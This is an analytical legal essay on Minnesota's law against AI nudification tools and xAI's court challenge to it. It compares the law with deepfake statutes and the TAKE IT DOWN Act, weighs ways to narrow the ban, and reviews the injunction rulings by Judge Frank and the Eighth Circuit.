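| | Minnesota nudification law | Minnesota civil deepfake law | Minnesota criminal deepfake law | TAKE IT DOWN crime | TAKE IT DOWN removal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Owners of easy-to-use tools; anyone who advertises them | Anyone who shares a fake | Anyone who shares a fake | Anyone who publishes a fake online | Platforms for users' content; services that deal in non-consensual images |
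| Knowledge or purpose | None stated | Knew the person had not agreed to public sharing | Shared intentionally; knew or should have known there was no consent | Published knowingly; also harm or intent to harm (adults), or intent to abuse or arouse (children) | None beyond a valid request |
| Body parts | Genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, breast | Genitals, pubic area, anus, nipple; also sexual acts | Same as the civil law | Genitals, pubic area, anus, female nipple, all uncovered; also sexual acts | Same as the crime |
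| Consent exception | No | Yes, for consent to sharing | Yes, for consent to sharing | Yes, for adults | Yes |
| Safe harbor | None for taking precautions; Section 230 unchanged | Section 230 unchanged | Services not liable solely for others' content | People who merely provide a connection | No liability for removing images in good faith |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 per access, download or use, plus damages | $100,000 to the victim, plus damages and profits | Three years in prison | Two years (adults) or three (children) | $53,088 per violation |
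| Challenges and enforcement | On hold since October 2 | State's brief cites no cases | State's brief cites no cases; *Casillas* upheld a similar law | First sentence in September 2026, with other crimes | FTC warning letters in May 2026 |

The appeals court's unexplained hold on the nudification law, which MPR News reported, is no evidence that the other laws are better drafted.

### How Minnesota could narrow its ban

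Masnick (2026) wants society to shun both Grok and the apps, but in *nudify* he still calls the Minnesota law "ridiculously overbroad". Shunning may influence a company that needs advertisers, but it has little effect on an anonymous site whose customers want secrecy. A better-drafted ban is a more serious alternative, and legislators could narrow the present one in several ways.

Adding a knowledge requirement would protect a company whose filter fails in a way nobody expected, but the first people harmed by that failure would have no claim. If the state had to prove that someone at the company knew about a particular picture, almost every automated tool would escape liability, including sites that only make nude images. Companies would also have a reason not to check what their tools produce. If it were enough that a company knew, or should have known, that its tool regularly undresses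 people, nudify sites would remain liable, and xAI might too, because its own enforcement figures show that it knows some users make illegal images.

Another option is to cover only tools designed or marketed for nudification. The law would then not apply to family-photo restorers, clothing retailers and most image generators. Nudify sites would probably respond by calling themselves photo editors, so the law would need something like the copyright statute's test of whether a product has other significant uses. But this change would also exempt general image generators that easily undress people, unless they were advertised for that purpose. A law that did not cover a product like Grok would be less effective, so this is the easiest alternative for the state to reject.

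Replacing the current list of body parts with the one xAI prefers, from the deepfake statutes, would remove images of people in running shorts and swimming trunks from the ban. But xAI's preferred list includes the nipple "of an individual", and only the separate law on genuine private images limits this to women. A realistic picture of a shirtless male politician might therefore be more clearly covered under that list than under the current one, where a court could decide that a man's chest is not a "breast". The federal definition would solve this problem because it excludes male nipples.

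Either list would also permit most unwanted bikini edits. A compromise could keep the longer list but cover swimwear and underwear only when the edit presents the person sexually. That would protect more women than the shorter list and still allow most clothing try-ons, but the rule would be vaguer and harder to apply with filters.

A consent exception would allow a woman to edit her own photograph, or to have an image made of her planned breast reconstruction. Congress has already written a usable definition of consent in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from fraud or coercion. Minnesota could limit the exception to adults and make the company responsible for checking consent. A company that only asked users to tick a box would then be liable if a user lied.

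Some users would still get past an identity check with stolen documents or a coerced partner. The loss of protection should be small, though, since a company that did not want to run such checks could refuse all nude edits. The ban does little harm to consenting adults because, as the state argues, they can pose for a photograph, but that is no reason to think banning their pictures protects anyone else. The lack of an exception for consent is therefore probably the present law's greatest weakness under strict scrutiny.

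A safe harbor for companies with reasonable safeguards would address xAI's complaint about strict liability, but it would weaken the incentive to improve filters beyond the required standard. Suppose Minnesotans make 290,000 attempts to create nudified images in a year, a rough estimate based on the height of the Grok episode. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts lets 290 images through, and one that stops 99.99% lets through 29. If the safe harbor required only the weaker filter, a company would have no financial reason under this law to prevent the other 261. Legislators could strengthen the incentive by raising the standard as filters improve. They could also let victims obtain court orders requiring a company that qualifies to fix a known failure, even if it owed no penalty.

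A narrower law could exempt satire. The civil deepfake statute protects a fake on a matter of public interest if sharing it serves a lawful public purpose and the sharer clearly labels it and tries in good faith to prevent further spread. Labeling a nudified picture of a classmate "AI-generated" would not be enough for a nudify site to qualify. But an image generator makes the picture before anyone knows how the user will share it, so legislators might have to let companies rely on a visible label and the user's stated purpose, which some users would abuse.

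The most promising alternative would keep general-purpose image generators within the ban but add a consent exception and a demanding safe harbor. Nudify sites would face about as much liability as they do now. The law would differ mainly in how it treats images that get past good filters, and Minnesota could argue that even a few hundred victims a year are too many. It would then have to show that strict liability prevents some of those images, rather than only penalizing companies for failures they can't avoid.

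### Whether action against tools reduces their use

Evidence on whether users of a closed service just move to another would help both sides. If they do, the ban protects fewer people than it seems to. A narrower law against tools would have the same problem, and laws against sharing would look better by comparison.

X's restrictions on Grok in January are the best example of a company quickly reducing the number of these images. But they did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, so some demand may have moved there. X also acted after a worldwide outcry and the threat of investigations, so this example can't show how much a penalty like Minnesota's adds to that pressure.

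In a FOX 9 test in August, Grok refused a request that other sites still carried out, which points to the same limit. The test used one photograph and proves little about the whole market, but it suggests that a large American company is easier to influence than the sites a determined user would try next.

San Francisco's 2024 lawsuit against nudify sites should offer a better measure, because it started with a count of visits. A useful follow-up would count visits to those sites and any replacements, since an operator can reopen under a new name. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office repeats the 2024 figure but doesn't give a later one.

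App stores seem to have had limited success enforcing their own rules. In February 2026, after Apple and Google had removed some nudify apps, Representative Hanson told the House commerce committee that such apps were "readily available in nearly every app store". Her remark suggests that removing individual apps had not kept others out, although it was not a survey and there might have been many more apps without the removals.

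Minnesota's law was in force for two months before it went on hold, so researchers could compare visits to nudify sites from Minnesota and Wisconsin before August, during those two months and afterwards. The period is short and some users can disguise their location, but a fall in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin would still be better evidence than either side has offered. Knowing who stopped would be especially useful. Schoolchildren who try whatever app is at hand may give up when it disappears, so a ban that determined offenders can evade might still prevent many of the pictures that students share at school.

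## How the courts ruled on blocking the law

Judge Frank refused on July 31, September 4 and September 9 to stop Minnesota from enforcing its nudification law while xAI's lawsuit continues, mainly because xAI had waited until the week the law took effect to sue. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted xAI's request without explaining why.

### The test for an injunction

A constitutional case can last for years, so a judge may have to decide whether the state can enforce a law before knowing whether it is valid. People lose speech they had a right to if the judge allows enforcement and the law turns out to be unconstitutional, but blocking a valid law leaves the people it was meant to help unprotected.

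Judges in the Eighth Circuit decide whether to grant an injunction by weighing four factors from *Dataphase Systems v. C L Systems* (1981), which Stras (2026) quotes in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*. The factors are the threat of irreparable harm to the party requesting the injunction, how that harm compares with the injury the injunction would cause the other side, the requesting party's chance of winning, and the public interest. No single factor is supposed to be decisive, but in practice the Eighth Circuit lets a judge refuse an injunction solely because the requesting party has not shown irreparable harm.

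According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, the test is harder for plaintiffs challenging a statute, who must show that they will probably win, while plaintiffs in other cases may need to show only a fair chance of winning. The reasoning is that a law passed by elected legislators deserves more deference than, say, a company's business decision.

### Judge Frank's three refusals

xAI filed one emergency motion on July 29, asking for both a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. Frank (2026), in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison*, refused the restraining order two days later, and his only reason was timing. xAI had moved nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect, which suggested to Frank "that harm is not immediate".

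Frank had also told the two sides to discuss keeping things as they were so that he could hear the case at a normal pace. According to AI Challenge Watch, xAI wanted the restraining order only if Minnesota would not promise to hold off enforcement. The parties could not agree, and Frank did not say which side had refused or on what terms. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office later accused xAI of "manufacturing an unnecessary emergency". The complaint is fair about the filing date, but Minnesota could have removed most of the emergency by promising not to enforce the law for a few weeks.

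Frank heard the request for a preliminary injunction on August 19 and denied it on September 4. He again relied on the delay, writing that it "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", as quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. xAI had warned of penalties and said it could lose money and users if it changed Grok, but Frank found that it had not shown these losses were likely to happen soon, eWeek reported.

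xAI's own precautions also hurt its request, according to eWeek, because the company had already changed Grok's image tools for Minnesotans by the time Frank ruled. Those changes did make a penalty less likely. But a company that obeys a speech law out of fear can always show a lower risk of punishment than one that defies it. If the changes blocked lawful pictures too, they were part of the harm.

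Frank found the comparison of harms easier. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, he concluded "without hesitation" that it tipped "steeply" toward the state. Legislators had passed the law almost unanimously to protect people from a harm that xAI did not dispute. This is the least satisfying part of his ruling, because a state has no legitimate interest in enforcing a law that violates the Constitution. The weight of Minnesota's interest therefore depends partly on whether the law is valid.

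Frank did not decide that question when he refused the injunction in September. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* quotes his concluding sentence, which gives only two grounds for the refusal: xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and the balance of harms favoured the state.

xAI appealed the same day. It also asked Frank to block enforcement during the appeal, since the federal appellate rules normally require a party to try the trial judge first. Such requests seldom succeed, because the judge has just rejected the same arguments. Frank refused on the same grounds as before, Miller reported on September 9.

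### *Kohls v. Ellison* and the cost of waiting

In July, Frank supported his view of the delay by citing the trial court's decision in *Kohls v. Ellison*, the challenge to Minnesota's ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections. The case began with a fake campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Christopher Kohls made the video, Musk shared it on X without saying it was a parody, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, reposted Musk's post. Kohls and Franson then sued Ellison.

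The Eighth Circuit ruled against both of them in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints much of the opinion. Franson had waited sixteen months after the law passed before seeking a preliminary injunction. She pointed out that legislators had amended the law in the meantime, but the court answered that the amendments changed only when the ban applied and how severe the penalties were. She had also voted for the law, so she could hardly claim she was unaware of it. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that her delay undercut the "sense of urgency" that usually accompanies such a motion, Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported.

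*Kohls* clearly lets a judge refuse an injunction because of delay, even in a First Amendment case. It is less clear that the decision justifies refusing one to xAI, which sued much sooner and before the law took effect. The table also includes three lawsuits over Minnesota's 2026 ban on prediction markets, which the state Attorney General's Office cites as examples of prompt challenges.

| Challenge | Wait before suing | Was the law already in force? | Result |
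|---|---|---|---|
| Franson, election deepfakes | 16 months | Yes | Injunction refused, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal |
| xAI, nudification | 81 days | No, it took effect five days later | Frank refused an injunction, but the Eighth Circuit granted one for the appeal |
| Three suits over prediction markets | Eight days at most, by the state's dates | No | The court ruled on July 27, before the law took effect |

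The prediction-market suits are Minnesota's best evidence that xAI could have sued earlier. The last challenger in those suits sued on June 3, and the court ruled less than eight weeks later. xAI could therefore have spent about four weeks preparing its case and still have had a reasonable chance of a ruling before August 1. Instead, it sued on the day the court decided the prediction-market case. xAI had also sued late in California, where it challenged the training-data law three days before that law took effect.

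xAI told the appeals court that it had not delayed, MPR News reported. The best legal argument for that position appears in a brief from the *Kohls* case. Schulman, Bednarz and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, asked all the Eighth Circuit's active judges to reconsider the ruling against Franson. They cited two earlier decisions, *McKinney v. Southern Bakeries* (2015) and *Ng v. Board of Regents* (2023), in which the court treated delay as important only if the harm had already happened and a court could no longer restore the earlier situation. On July 27 the Minnesota law had not yet harmed anyone's speech, so an order could still have prevented all of the harm.

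The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, so the February ruling stands. But xAI can use the argument without asking anyone to overrule *Kohls*, because it asked for protection before the law applied, whereas Franson had lived under the law she challenged for more than a year. Minnesota also relies on *Benisek v. Lamone* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required "reasonable diligence" from people seeking an injunction. The voters in that case had waited six years to seek an injunction against an election map.

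xAI's delay is fair evidence that the company was not very worried, and it left the state and the judge little time to deal with a difficult case. But it says much less about Grok's users. If the law stops a Minnesotan from making a lawful picture in August, her loss is the same whether xAI sued in May or July.

Minnesota's main advantage on appeal is that appeals courts defer to trial judges on such matters. The judges in *Kohls* ruled only that denying Franson's motion was not an abuse of discretion, without deciding that she deserved to lose it. Appeals judges could uphold Frank's ruling on the same basis even if they would have excused the delay themselves.

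#### A parody label

The *Kohls* ruling also affects the dispute over satire. The election law also has a realism test, and the Eighth Circuit held that Kohls's video fell outside the ban because he had labelled it a parody, so the law did not threaten him. According to Schulman and colleagues, his lawyers objected that the label was only in the video's title, that many people reposted the video without it, and that the law has no exception for parody.

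The decision should help Minnesota argue that a clearly labelled picture of a shirtless president is legal, but a nudify site that labels its fake images could also cite it.

### Whether lost speech is enough

xAI has a well-known Supreme Court precedent on irreparable harm. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), three justices wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time" is an irreparable injury, and a majority adopted the statement in 2020. If that rule applied to every First Amendment case, xAI would need only to show that it would probably win.

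Two weeks before xAI sued, the Eighth Circuit ruled in *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026) that judges must examine irreparable harm separately before granting an injunction, even when speech is involved. Four members of a North Dakota family had criticised a county park board at a meeting. The board then voted not to renew the leases on their summer campsites, and the family sued for retaliation. A trial judge thought they would probably win and granted an injunction, presuming that they met the rest of the test, but the appeals court threw it out.

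The family in *Maixner* had lost their campsites, a loss they valued at $450,000 in their claim, but the board had not stopped them from speaking at meetings. *Maixner* therefore helps Minnesota if xAI's injury is a loss of money, but much less if the law is preventing people from making lawful pictures.

Five weeks later, the same court was far less demanding. The Minnesota Voters Alliance wanted to tell people that felons on supervised release cannot vote. State law lets them vote, and another Minnesota law makes it a crime to knowingly spread false information about voting with the intent to keep someone from voting. Stras held that the ban violated the First Amendment as applied to the group and ordered a preliminary injunction. He listed the *Dataphase* factors but discussed only whether the group was likely to win. Two of the three judges in that case, Raymond Gruender and Jonathan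 Kobes, had also decided *Maixner*.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Alliance faced punishment for its own statements, so the judges may have thought its harm too obvious to need discussion. The trial judge in *Maixner* had relied on *Minnesota Citizens Concerned for Life v. Swanson*, a 2012 decision by the full Eighth Circuit, to presume irreparable harm, and Stras cited the same decision when he ordered the injunction for the Alliance. A three-judge panel cannot overrule the full court, so xAI can argue that a likely violation of free speech still largely establishes irreparable harm.

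xAI's position is somewhere between the family's and the Alliance's. Its own losses are financial, like the campsites, while any lost speech is mostly its users'. Whether xAI has shown irreparable harm may therefore depend on whether it can assert their rights, an issue that also affects its chance of winning. Frank could avoid ruling on the First Amendment, but he could not entirely separate harm from the rest of the case.

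Even xAI's financial losses might count as irreparable harm. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office describes them as "readily compensable with damages", but a federal court generally cannot order a state to pay damages, because states have sovereign immunity. In *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC* (1996), the Eighth Circuit accepted that a financial loss is irreparable if the party that suffers it cannot recover it. The campers in *Maixner* did not face this obstacle, because a county park board lacks a state's immunity. xAI would still have to prove that its losses were likely, and its single declaration did not persuade Frank.

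### What an unexplained order shows

The Eighth Circuit's one-sentence order gives no reasons, so they can only be inferred from the circumstances. Judges weigh much the same four factors when they decide whether to block a law during an appeal. In *Brady v. National Football League* (2011), the Eighth Circuit called the chance of success the most important of them. The judges who sided with xAI therefore probably thought it had at least a serious argument, and they cannot have considered its delay reason enough to deny its request.

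The order also changed the status quo. Minnesota had been free to enforce the law for two months, and the judges stopped it from doing so, at least against xAI. They could have refused and heard the appeal quickly instead. The Eighth Circuit (2025) did that in another case in November 2025, when it denied an injunction pending appeal in one line and scheduled oral argument for January.

Short orders like these are common, and a court sometimes explains its reasoning later. On January 21, 2026, the Eighth Circuit sided with the federal government, without giving reasons, in a case about immigration agents' treatment of protesters in Minnesota, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Appeals court pauses temporary ban on immigration agents retaliating against protesters*. Five days later, the Eighth Circuit (2026) concluded in a published opinion that the trial judge's injunction was "unlikely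 to survive" the appeal. The judges in that case evidently considered who would win. The judges who ruled for xAI may have done the same, or they may have been more worried about penalties of $500,000 an image than convinced by xAI's First Amendment argument.

A law blocked during an appeal can still be upheld in the end, as an older case shows. In 1998 the Eighth Circuit blocked Missouri's limits on campaign contributions while it considered an appeal, and later ruled that they were unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), and the limits survived.

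The October order is good news for xAI and modest evidence that the Eighth Circuit doubts the law, but it does not bind the judges who decide the appeal. They could still uphold Frank's ruling because of the delay, as in *Kohls*, without deciding the First Amendment question.

### Whether nudify sites are protected too

The order most likely protects only xAI, the only plaintiff, which asked Frank for nothing broader. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably have no power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. xAI can get complete relief without the order also protecting a website that sells fake nudes. The Eighth Circuit applied the *CASA* limit six weeks before the October order, when Stras restricted the injunction in the voting case to the Alliance and its members.

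The Reuters story that MPR News published describes the whole law as on hold, but it does not quote the order, so that description could be shorthand. The judges might have worded the order more broadly than xAI's original request, but that would be surprising so soon after *CASA*. The owner of a dedicated nudify site would be taking a large risk by relying on the headlines.

If the narrower reading is right, the law still applies to sites whose only product is fake nudes, where Minnesota's argument for it is strongest. It also applies to other makers of general image generators, including xAI's competitors, unless they bring their own lawsuits.

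The order may not fully protect xAI. Ellison is the only defendant, and an injunction normally binds the defendant and people acting with him. A Minnesotan who finds a fake nude of herself made with Grok is neither, so she can probably still sue xAI under the new law. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), which concerned a Texas abortion law that private people enforced through lawsuits, the Supreme Court refused to let clinics sue state judges and clerks to stop them from handling those cases. If the Minnesotan sued, xAI would have to raise the First Amendment as a defence in her lawsuit.

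Courts have also not settled whether Minnesota could later penalise xAI for images made while the order was in force. When the issue came up in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), Justice John Paul Stevens thought that a federal judge could not grant permanent immunity from a state law that turned out to be valid. Justice Thurgood Marshall disagreed, and thought that people who relied on an injunction should be safe from later penalties. A cautious company might therefore keep its restrictions in place until the case ends.

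### What changed for Grok's users in Minnesota

xAI told the court that it had disabled nudification for Minnesotans and added restrictions to Grok Imagine that applied only in that state, eWeek reported. The claim is awkward, because xAI's policy already banned nudifying real people everywhere. Either Minnesotans got a stricter filter than other users, or Grok could still undress people in the other 49 states.

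The company also reported that "moderation" of image-editing requests from Minnesota rose by more than 10%. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the law's effect on users, but it is unclear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If Grok had previously stopped 1,000 of every 10,000 editing requests, a 10% rise would mean 1,100, while a rise of ten percentage points would mean 2,000. The figure also does not separate attempts to undress someone from harmless edits. xAI could distinguish them by checking a sample of the extra requests that Grok refused.

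It remains unclear whether xAI restored these features after October 2, whether Ellison took action against any company in the two months when the law applied to everyone, and whether any victim has sued under the law.

### Where the case stands

The appeal was still undecided on November 4, when Kosseff wrote about the Eighth Circuit's review of the law. The dates for briefs and oral argument are uncertain, as is the future role of the Justice Department or other outside groups.

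Recent cases suggest that a decision could take a long time. Kohls and Franson waited thirteen months for the Eighth Circuit to rule on their appeal. In the voting case, the judges took ten months after submission to decide, though they decided *Maixner* in less than four. If xAI's appeal takes as long as *Kohls*, the ruling will come in the autumn of 2027, and the injunction could protect the company until then.

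The judges could agree with Frank about the delay, which would end the injunction without ruling on free speech. They could find that he was wrong about irreparable harm and send the case back for him to consider xAI's chance of winning. Or they could assess that chance themselves, as Stras did in the voting case, and order a preliminary injunction that would last until the lawsuit ends.

Minnesota's motion to dismiss the suit is still pending before Frank. On August 26 both sides asked him to postpone the hearing on it until he had ruled on the preliminary injunction. AI Challenge Watch describes his September 1 order as a stay "pending appeal", although xAI did not appeal until three days later. The stay either ended with his ruling on September 4 or covers the appeal, in which case he may not rule on the motion until the Eighth Circuit has finished.

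A long pause would repeat what the Eighth Circuit criticised in *Kohls*. The parties in that case also stopped work in the trial court during the appeal, because the challengers wanted the appeals judges' guidance on the First Amendment. Colloton replied that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" unnecessary to a decision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. He added that the trial court could probably have moved toward a final ruling in the year the parties spent waiting.
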